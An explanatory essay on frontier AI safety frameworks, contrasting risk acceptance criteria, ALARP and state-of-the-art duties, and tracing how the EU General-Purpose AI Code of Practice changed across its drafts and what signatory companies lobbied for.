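# How frontier AI developers have answered demands for acceptable risk and state-of-the-art safeguards

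## What are developers being asked to do?

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). Since 2023, governments and researchers have pressed these companies to guard against severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. The companies have responded in consultations and public letters, by signing or refusing to sign codes of practice, and by writing their own rules.

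A safety framework is a company's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards they need. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: the five above, plus Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

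Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company identifies a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and, for each, describes a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. In the version METR quoted, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company then tests its models, and if one crosses a threshold, the company must protect the model's parameters from theft and limit what users can get out of it. Nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds of this kind, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

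The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but they are becoming compulsory in the United States. Three states have passed laws on them, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, but each developer chooses the thresholds its framework must describe. ARI wants the federal government to hold the frameworks to minimum standards.

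People repeatedly propose three demands for those standards, and often confuse them. The first is that a developer decide by stated criteria whether a risk is acceptable. The second is that it keep reducing a risk, even one below its limit, for as long as that is reasonably practicable. The third is that it use state-of-the-art safeguards. A developer can meet one of these demands and fail another, so it matters which one it has agreed to.

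### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place. The decision to accept a risk is about the residual risk.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a model that picks up knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer trains the model on human ratings so that it refuses dangerous requests. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some dangerous requests will still get through. The person safety engineers call the risk owner must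 then accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

The risk owner needs risk acceptance criteria for that decision, which are tests, fixed in advance, for whether a risk is acceptable. Older industries use numerical criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites American aviation, where a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

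Researchers have suggested similar limits for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a cap on the increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a sketch in which a risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

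A capability threshold, by contrast, describes what a model can do. The harm that follows also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what obstacles they face. Ziosi and colleagues object that thresholds used as a proxy for risk often neglect such factors, which makes it harder to judge how strong the safeguards need to be. A developer that finds its model can help a novice make a known pathogen has learned that harm is possible, but it still has to decide how large a chance of that harm it will tolerate.

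Proposals differ on who should set the limit on risk. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would have the regulator set it and require developers to present evidence that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of practices for companies to consider, leaves the thresholds to the companies. It suggests that they consult outsiders, because a wrong choice may harm society at large.

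The developer bears the burden of proof in both versions, though the burden is much lighter when the developer also wrote the limit. One way to meet this burden is to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reader of a safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds that a developer must both show that it followed its own framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

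### Reducing the risk further

An acceptance limit requires nothing more of a developer whose risk is already below it. British safety law goes further and requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This duty matters most between the two nuclear figures above, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, where an operator may run its plant but must keep looking for ways to cut the risk.

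In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled that a mine owner had to weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could decline a safety measure only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains this test to its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it adopts the measure *unless* the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay more than the measure is expected to save. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified.

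UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the files of Britain's pipeline operators, has the rule as a formula. A company may decline a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF is the "disproportion factor". Nobody has fixed its value. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis HSE reports rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count.

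Under ALARP, the law sets the general test and the regulator specifies what meets it in practice. HSE recognises certain measures as good practice after discussion with employers, unions and trade associations, and in most cases a company complies by following them. The company must show that anything further would be grossly disproportionate. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the regulations on major accident hazards), operators of the most hazardous chemical sites make this demonstration in the safety report they have to produce.

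The UK government's 2023 document suggested carrying this over to frontier AI, so that a developer might accept a risk only once it had reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This was one example in a list of options, none of which the government mandated. In a fuller proposal, Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, ask developers to apply ALARP across a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and to record each step. They think too much current work on AI safety cases amounts to testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong with it.

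They also offer ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") for cases where a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation. The severity then looks infinite, so no residual risk could be acceptable. ALARP lets a risk owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. I doubt this helps as much as they hope.

 

If the harm is infinite, any cost is small by comparison, and ALARP would require every measure that lowers the chance of it at all. The test is usable only once someone has assigned the catastrophe a finite value.

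ALARP is also hard to apply to frontier AI because it relies on good practice, and regulators have recognised little of it in this field. For new technologies, HSE tells its staff to follow what good practice there is and then work from first principles, comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, in monetary terms if necessary. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to this setting, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price. HSE itself says such an analysis can never be the sole argument in an ALARP decision.

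### Using the best safeguards

A state-of-the-art duty compares a developer's safeguards with the best that anyone knows how to build. The EU Code is the European Union's voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

ALARP is less demanding in this respect. HSE warns its inspectors not to assume that the best available control is reasonably practicable, or that a high standard becomes the norm because a few employers have adopted it. A company that has exceeded the legal standard may even drop back to it. Under a state-of-the-art duty, by contrast, an advance at one laboratory can raise the standard the others must meet.

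Comparing a developer's safeguards with the best known ones does not measure how much risk remains. A developer can use all the best known safeguards and still release a model that is too dangerous, because those safeguards may be weak. It may also have to buy very expensive safeguards to remove a trivial risk, unless the duty requires the expense to be proportionate to the risk.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) makes a related criticism of the European Commission's draft rules for high-risk AI systems, which called for reducing risks "as far as possible". The paper argues that, in practice, a vaguely defined state of the art would determine how much risk society has to bear, with no principle behind it. It recommends ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". ALARP was the softer option in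 that debate, but it would be a stricter standard for a frontier developer bound only by a limit it chose itself.

The state of the art changes with research, and no single body sets it. Frontier developers do much of that research, so they help define the standard they have to meet. They have to show that their safeguards keep up with it, and the regulator has to know the field well enough to check.

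### One safeguard, several answers

The numbers in the following example are invented. Real ones are hard to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the companies' documents and found none that expressed risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

Suppose a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion, which is below the developer's own limit of 1 in 500. A new safeguard would cost $30 million a year and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. This would reduce the expected loss from $10 million a year (0.001 × $10 billion) to $1 million, a benefit of $9 million a year. The safeguard would therefore cost about 3.3 times its benefit.

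| Test | Working | Must the developer adopt the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's acceptance limit | 1 in 1,000 is already below 1 in 500 | No |
| Plain cost-benefit | $30 million is more than $9 million | No |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | $30 million is more than $27 million | No |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | $30 million is less than $90 million | Yes |
| State of the art | The dollar figures do not settle it | Only if it is at the forefront and proportionate |

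The two ALARP rows differ only in the factor, so whoever chooses the factor determines the result. Under HSE's rules of thumb, the factor would be closer to 10 if this counted as a high risk to the public and closer to 2 if it counted as a low one. The $9 million covers losses to everyone. A developer that counted only its own losses would see a smaller benefit and have less reason to act.

Small changes in the estimates can also change the answer, so HSE advises companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer holds. If the disaster would cost $12 billion, the benefit rises to $10.8 million, and ALARP requires the safeguard even with a factor of 3. The starting probability depends on whether the developer counts all the harm its model could do or only the marginal risk, the part that other available models and tools do not already make possible.

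For frontier AI, a risk estimate that was off by only 20% would be very good. Suppose instead that the developer has underestimated the chance of disaster tenfold, that the true figure is 1 in 100, and that the safeguard still removes nine-tenths of the risk. The benefit is then $90 million a year, three times the cost, so cost-benefit analysis alone is enough to require the safeguard. Without the safeguard, the developer's risk is five times its own limit, though it believes the risk is half the limit.

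## What does the EU Code require, and what did its drafts require?

The EU Code is based on a binding law, the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 55(1) of the Act gives four duties to companies that provide models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents to the authorities, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

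Article 55 leaves most of the three demands open. It applies "state of the art" to the tools for evaluating a model, not to safeguards. It requires companies to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't say how far they must reduce them.

The EU Code fills these gaps for the companies that sign it. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and they produced three drafts. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues wrote the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the final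 safety and security rules in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Text | Limit on risk | How far to reduce the risk | Standard for safeguards | Decision to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A tier at which risk is "intolerable" without safeguards | Below intolerable, with an account of how the developer will minimise it "beyond that" | "Proportionally necessary" | Developer sets conditions for stopping, and for continuing anyway |
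| December 2024 | An "unacceptable" tier for every identified risk | To acceptable levels, with a margin of safety | Framework includes the best known procedures | Developer gives its reasons, for example that safeguards bring the risk under the unacceptable tier |
| March 2025 | An "unacceptable" tier for at least four listed risks | To acceptable levels, "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate" | "Proportionate and state-of-the-art" | Comparison with the limit "informs" the decision |
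| July 2025 (final) | Capability tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | To an acceptable level | "Appropriate" | Only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |

### The early drafts

The first draft came closest to requiring developers to keep reducing a risk that was already below its limit. Under Measure 12, a developer's safety framework had to match each level of danger with safeguards that kept systemic risk below an intolerable level "at a minimum". It also had to describe how the developer would minimise the risk beyond that. Taken literally, minimising a risk is stricter than ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets an operator stop once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But the draft only required a description of how the developer would minimise the risk, written by the developer itself.

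The same draft gave developers a way around the limit. They had to state the conditions under which they would not go ahead with a model. Sub-Measure 14.2 also required them to state what would let them go ahead despite those conditions, such as a cost-benefit analysis. A developer could therefore have argued that a model's benefits outweighed a risk that its safeguards had failed to remove.

The second draft replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable" and required developers to justify where they drew the line. They also had to explain why they expected their safeguards to reduce the risk to acceptable levels, and to say so if no adequate safeguards existed yet. Where possible, they were to define their tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies. The drafters removed this scale from the third draft because, they explained, it contradicted the freedom they had given companies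 to define tiers differently. Without it, two companies can both promise to avoid unacceptable risk but mean very different levels of risk.

### The clause that disappeared

Commitment II.6 of the third draft would have committed signatories to adopting safeguards to reduce systemic risks to acceptable levels "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". Signatories would also have had to ensure that the safeguards were "proportionate and state-of-the-art". The final text's counterpart, Commitment 5, commits signatories to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations" to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable. It omits the clause on further reduction and the express requirement that safeguards be state of the art.

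The detailed measures under the draft commitment were weaker than the commitment itself. Under Measure II.5.1 of the third draft, a developer that had found a risk acceptable still had to determine "whether the residual systemic risk nonetheless warrants additional mitigation" before going ahead. An operator under ALARP faces the same question and answers it with the gross disproportion test. The third draft had no such test, so a developer could decide that nothing more was warranted and proceed. Measure II.8.2 required the developer to explain to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, why the risk was acceptable, but did not specifically require it to explain why it had decided against further mitigation.

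Measure II.5.3 also required a developer that went ahead to make its best efforts to do so in stages, as necessary to keep risks below the unacceptable level and "appropriately mitigated below that level". For instance, the developer might first give access to vetted users, then admit others as monitoring results came in. The final text keeps staged access only as one example of a safeguard that a developer could choose.

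Measure II.6.2 called for state-of-the-art safeguards, but only ones that were proportionate to the risk, taking into account the developer's own acceptance criteria. The drafters added that such safeguards "need not always or necessarily mitigate all systemic risks to the greatest extent". A developer with lenient criteria could therefore have argued that modest safeguards were proportionate.

Even so, the final text omits the third draft's requirement that every signatory consider whether it should do more. The duty in the final text depends on the word "appropriate", which the third draft's glossary did not define. Samwald and colleagues define it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under Commitment 5, that purpose is to make the risks acceptable. It is hard to call a safeguard necessary for that purpose if the risk is already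 acceptable, though the safeguard may still be worth having.

The drafters explained many of their changes between the second and third drafts in notes printed under each commitment. The final text has no such notes, so readers cannot tell from its wording who wanted the clause removed or why.

### How a signatory decides whether to proceed

Without a requirement to reduce risks further, almost everything depends on how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 of the final text starts with the systemic risks the developer has identified, which must include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

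For each risk, the developer defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and the current model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For example, a developer might define three tiers for biological weapons: a model that repeats textbook facts, one that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and one that helps an expert design a new pathogen. If its latest model has reached the second tier, the third satisfies this requirement. For risks outside the four, the developer may use other criteria if tiers do not suit those risks.

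The second and third drafts required a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, but the final text only requires one that the model has not reached. Under the final text, every tier must also include capability and may include estimates of risk, whereas the drafts allowed a developer to define its tiers by expected harm alone. Measure 3.4 still requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to take the estimate into account when it decides. But the tiers need not refer to the estimate, which can be as loose as a score of "moderate". Marta Ziosi, one of the Code's vice-chairs, is the lead author of the 2026 paper on open problems in risk management, which criticizes the use of capability as a proxy for risk.

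Next, the developer describes how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. It must also justify how this method *ensures* that these risks are acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable" independently. Its glossary defines risk acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide whether their risks are acceptable, so each developer sets its own. The second draft provided for AI Office guidance on choosing an unacceptable level, and the third provided for best practices endorsed by international bodies. Measure 4.1 of the final Code mentions neither, although in recital (i) signatories accept that any AI Office guidance governs how the whole chapter is read.

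The developer then applies the test with a safety margin, an allowance for error between the measured risk and the limit. The margin has to cover three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model or its circumstances may change, for example if it becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them.

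The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not set a number. The third draft would have required developers to have a "sufficiently wide" margin and to make their best efforts to express it in numbers where possible.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is firmer than the third draft, in which developers used the comparison "to inform the decision" and could "otherwise address" the risks of a model already on sale. The final text also omits the first draft's provision for continuing based on a cost-benefit analysis.

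A developer whose model fails its criteria must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. The developer must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment. Measure 1.3 does not rule out loosening the criteria instead, but the developer would have to record how and why it changed its framework, and justify the new criteria under Measure 4.1.

If a model passes, Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case, except that the developer is arguing that it has met a limit it set itself.

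### Is there a duty to do more once the risk is acceptable?

Measure 1.2 of the final text sets out the full assessment in four steps. The developer identifies its systemic risks, analyses them, determines whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Under this measure alone, a developer that determines its risks are acceptable has completed the assessment.

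The safety margin is the most important of several other provisions that complicate this. In the previous section's invented example, a developer's limit is a 1-in-500 chance of disaster each year, its model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance, and a $30 million safeguard would cut this to 1 in 10,000. If the developer decides that its estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, the measured risk must be no higher than 1 in 2,500 (1/500 ÷ 5). The model fails at 1 in 1,000, so the developer must act, and adding the safeguard would be enough. With a margin of two, the model just passes, and Measure 4.2 lets the developer proceed without the safeguard.

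A wide margin can therefore force a developer to act well before it reaches its nominal limit. But the margin only guards against error and doesn't depend on what a further improvement would cost. If the same safeguard cost $1 million a year instead of $30 million, it would still prevent $9 million a year in expected losses, so ALARP would require it. Under Measure 4.2, a developer whose model passes with a margin of two could still leave it out. The third draft would at least have required the developer to consider whether the remaining risk warranted the safeguard.

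Under Measure 4.2, a developer must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable, and it must ensure that the risk will *remain* acceptable before it proceeds. It must keep its safeguards in place after passing the assessment, since Commitment 5 covers the entire life of the model. If users find a new way around the safeguards, the grounds for accepting the risk may no longer hold, in which case the developer must update its report and repeat the full assessment.

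Another paragraph of Measure 1.2 is more open-ended. Under it, signatories "continuously" assess a model's risks and implement mitigations throughout the model's life, taking the results into account. The paragraph does not require the risk to have become unacceptable first, so a regulator could use it to argue that a developer should respond to any bad news, even if the model is still within its limit. However, the paragraph does not specify how much the developer would have to do, and any safeguard the developer adds has to be "appropriate" in Commitment 5's sense.

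The Code sets a more definite minimum for security against theft. Under Commitment 6, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. An appendix lists protections such as encrypting the model's parameters, checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them and limiting how many people have access. A signatory that departs from the list must achieve the same objectives in another way.

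The third draft called for security that was state of the art and met at least level SL3 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Commitment 6 of the final Code requires neither. It also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

Signatories remain subject to the AI Act. Article 55 requires them to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not mention acceptable levels of risk, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that they have met this requirement. A regulator could in principle demand more than the Code does, but it would need a source other than Commitment 5 for the standard.

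### What is left of the "state of the art"

The final text often uses the phrase "state-of-the-art", mostly in the rules on assessing risk. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate their models, to work out how harm might happen, and to estimate its likelihood and severity. They must also meet this standard when they draw out a model's full abilities for testing and when they check whether their safeguards work. Commitments 5 and 6, which require signatories to put safeguards in place, do not use the phrase and require only that the safeguards be appropriate.

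The Code might still require the higher standard in two ways. The first is through the safety framework, which Commitment 1 requires to be state of the art. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to keep it state of the art and to review it at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. The framework must describe which safeguards the developer would need at each tier, so a framework with outdated safeguards is arguably not state of the art.

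The third draft would have settled this point, because Measure II.1.5 required frameworks to incorporate "the best known measures and procedures" for mitigating systemic risk. In material for a possible recital, the drafters added that a state-of-the-art framework need not be the most thorough or conservative if it was proportionate. The final text has neither passage. A developer could argue that its advanced procedures for testing and decision-making make its *framework* advanced, even if it has chosen ordinary safeguards.

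The other route is recital (a), in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" state-of-the-art methods or better. They may use something less advanced only if it is enough to rule out systemic risk conclusively. This exception is much narrower than a finding that the risk is acceptable. In the example above, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster is within the developer's limit, but the developer has not ruled the disaster out. If the recital covers safeguards, it restores much of what Commitment II.6 would have required.

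The exception makes most sense for evaluations. Measure II.4.4 of the third draft similarly let a developer skip elaborate tests if a simple but rigorous one showed beyond reasonable doubt that a model was too weak to pose a given level of risk. It is harder to think of a basic safeguard that conclusively rules out the misuse of a capable model. Still, the recital refers to "measures" in general, and to both assessing and mitigating risk.

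The recital's force is also limited because signatories only "recognise" what the recitals contain, whereas they "commit" to the commitments, and because "often" leaves room for exceptions. The glossary also allows appropriate measures to consist of best practices. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art measure, which would make little sense if best practice were never enough. The recital supports a demand for better safeguards where the existing ones are weak, but the wording of the commitments favours a developer that uses best-practice safeguards and can properly justify its finding of acceptable risk.

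The meaning of "state of the art" has also changed. The second draft defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. The drafters proposed that 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should meet this standard, but dropped the target from the third draft because they thought companies could game it. They also wrote a general definition of the state of the art as whatever industry consensus or AI Office guidance recognised as the forefront.

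The final text uses "best practice" for the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, and sets the state of the art above that. The third draft's "state-of-the-art" safeguards, which an industry consensus could have defined, were therefore closer to what the final text calls best practice, and the change from Commitment II.6 to Commitment 5 is less drastic than the wording suggests. But the final definition does not specify who decides where the forefront lies, so a company accused of falling behind it can also dispute its location.

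Three more recitals affect how much a developer must do. Recital (c) makes assessment and mitigation proportionate to the systemic risks, particularly in the level of detail in documents and reports. Proportionality had a fuller meaning in the drafts, where the drafters' guiding principle was that a measure should be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for what it achieved. The final definition of "appropriate" keeps "suitable and necessary" but omits the limit on burden. A signatory that rejects a safeguard as too expensive would have to rely on recital (c), which makes measures proportionate to risks but does not mention cost. The recital also does not favour safety over cost, as a gross disproportion test does.

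Under recital (f), a company that achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means has advanced the state of the art. A cheaper filter that blocks as many dangerous requests as an expensive one could therefore meet the standard. The recital also favours precise methods, such as those that reduce the risk of biological weapons without making a model unduly less useful for medicine. This means signatories can use different methods from their competitors, as long as they can demonstrate the result.

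Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, which include much of what worries people about frontier AI. It applies the principle only to identifying systemic risks, where developers should consider current trends in the adoption and development of models. It does not specify how strong safeguards should be. For a poorly understood risk, their strength depends mainly on the safety margin the developer chooses under Measure 4.1.

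## What did the companies that signed the EU Code ask for and accept?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU Code between September 2024 and July 2025, and roughly 1,000 stakeholders took part in the discussions. The opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 427 written submissions from before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March 2025, and the next published version was the final one.

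Most participants commented through an online survey. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its response to the first draft, and this response shows the survey form. Respondents stated what kind of organisation they represented and chose which sections to comment on.

Developers of general-purpose models had other ways to give input. MLex's *AI model providers quizzed ahead of EU code of practice's first draft* reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were asked about their best practices before the first draft existed. The European Commission said in December 2024 that, after drafting began, the experts held separate workshops for these companies and took their feedback into account.

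### Which company submissions are public?

The best evidence comes from Germany's public Lobbyregister, where lobbyists file the papers they send to ministries and members of parliament. Google and Microsoft both filed papers on the Code, but they addressed them to the German authorities and may have told the drafters something different. Still, Germany had a seat on the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that had to approve the Code.

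The most detailed is a seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential, which Google sent to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025. The paper describes its contents as shared feedback from "providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models" but does not name the companies that endorsed it. Microsoft was probably one of them, because a sentence on technical documentation also appears word for word in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which Microsoft sent to the economy ministry two weeks earlier.

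Google also filed a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and a one-page brief for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice*. Microsoft followed up in April with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The register also lists a 102-page paper that Google sent to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the closing date for comments on the second draft. This paper may be Google's full response.

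No submission from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon or Mistral on the drafts appears to be public, so the public record of their positions mostly begins when they signed. Any of the four could have endorsed the joint paper. Amazon belongs to the trade association CCIA Europe, but an association's position is only weak evidence of what one member wanted.

### What the companies asked for and what they got

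The companies complained most often that drafts of the Code went beyond the AI Act. Google wrote that the second draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. Microsoft wanted the Code to set outcomes and leave the methods to the companies. The table compares the main requests about safety with the final text.

| Request | Who made it | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | Joint paper, Google, Microsoft | Still compulsory, with two exceptions |
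| Limit outside testers to an API, an interface for querying a model without holding its parameters | Joint paper | Companies may use an API for testing after release |
| Drop large-scale discrimination from the compulsory risks | Joint paper | Not on the compulsory list |
| Drop harmful manipulation from the compulsory risks | Microsoft | Still on the compulsory list |
| Stop prescribing performance indicators | Google | No indicators |
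| End six-monthly checks on whether a company follows its framework, or make them annual | Joint paper | A review at least every twelve months |
| Repeat evaluations after material changes, not every six months | Joint paper | Six-monthly reports on the most capable models, unless they are unchanged |
| Merge overlapping commitments | Microsoft | Ten safety commitments, down from sixteen |
| Set goals for security instead of prescribing methods | Microsoft | A list of protections, with freedom to achieve the same objectives differently |

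The companies got much of what they wanted on paperwork and on the choice of methods, but their requests may not have caused the changes. The drafters had hundreds of other submissions and sometimes had their own reasons. For example, Google argued that the indicators created perverse incentives. The drafters dropped one of them, a target for the share of evaluations that had to be state of the art, because they thought companies could game it. Their reason was close to Google's, but a critic of the companies might have made the same argument.

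Some well-known objections were about copyright or timing rather than how much risk is acceptable. The joint paper has more than a page on copyright, including objections to checking other people's datasets for infringing material and to handling complaints from rightsholders. Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (June 2025) includes a request for a grace period after the rules took effect on 2 August 2025. In the same paper, Microsoft asked for a more consequential change outside the Code. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and Microsoft wanted to raise the figure to 10^26. The presumption, and with it the safety chapter, would then not have applied to a model between the two figures. The figure was still 10^25 when the rules took effect.

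### External assessment

The companies objected to compulsory outside testing in nearly every paper they filed. In the joint paper, they proposed that the Code encourage it rather than require it, and only when the company lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself and could not show that its model posed no additional risk compared with models already on the EU market. They also suggested counting only "substantial" additional risk. Microsoft's April version added a third condition, that the company could find qualified assessors.

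Under either proposal, most frontier developers would never meet the first condition, however dangerous their models, because they have large and competent safety teams.

Microsoft argued that Recital 114 of the AI Act lets companies choose internal or external testing, that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks, and that nobody has established good criteria for judging whether their tests are valid. Google expected bottlenecks and worried about its intellectual property. The joint paper called giving outsiders access to a model's internal workings a "red line" because it could make the model easier to steal.

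Trade associations took the same side. In *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), ten of them, including CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance, said that mandatory third-party involvement was among the requirements that went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe (2024) had already warned that measures in the second draft would "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models".

The worries about theft and a shortage of assessors are reasonable. But a developer under the Code chooses its own limit on risk. If it also does all the measuring, nobody outside the company has tested the model before the company declares the risk acceptable.

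The final *Safety & Security Chapter* kept the requirement that independent evaluators test a model in addition to the testing by the company's own staff (Appendix 3.5). The first exception is for a model that is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. This resembles the companies' "additional risk" test. However, the company must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, as it would if the model were its own, so it usually could not use a rival's closed model as the reference.

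A company may also go without outside evaluators if it started looking early and found none who were qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a company that normally allows for its risk estimates being wrong by a factor of two might have to allow for a factor of three, which would lower the highest measured risk it could accept by a third. The Code does not specify how much stricter the company must be.

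After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can do this through an API, as the joint paper had requested.

### Which risks need a limit

The Code only requires a company to decide whether a risk is acceptable once the company has identified that risk as systemic. A company that gets a risk removed from the compulsory list may therefore never have to set a limit for it.

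The second draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. In the joint paper, the companies argued that discrimination depends on how a customer deploys a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks for potential consideration. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, treats the change as a victory for Google and Microsoft, which had requested it in identical words. But the drafters were evidently considering the removal before they received the joint paper, because the paper refers to an open question on their feedback form that had suggested it.

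In April, Microsoft used almost the same sentence to argue against including harmful manipulation. It said that this risk, too, depends on deployment decisions and is "especially difficult to measure at the model level", and that other parts of the AI Act already prohibit manipulative techniques. This time the request failed, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

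### State-of-the-art safeguards and further reduction

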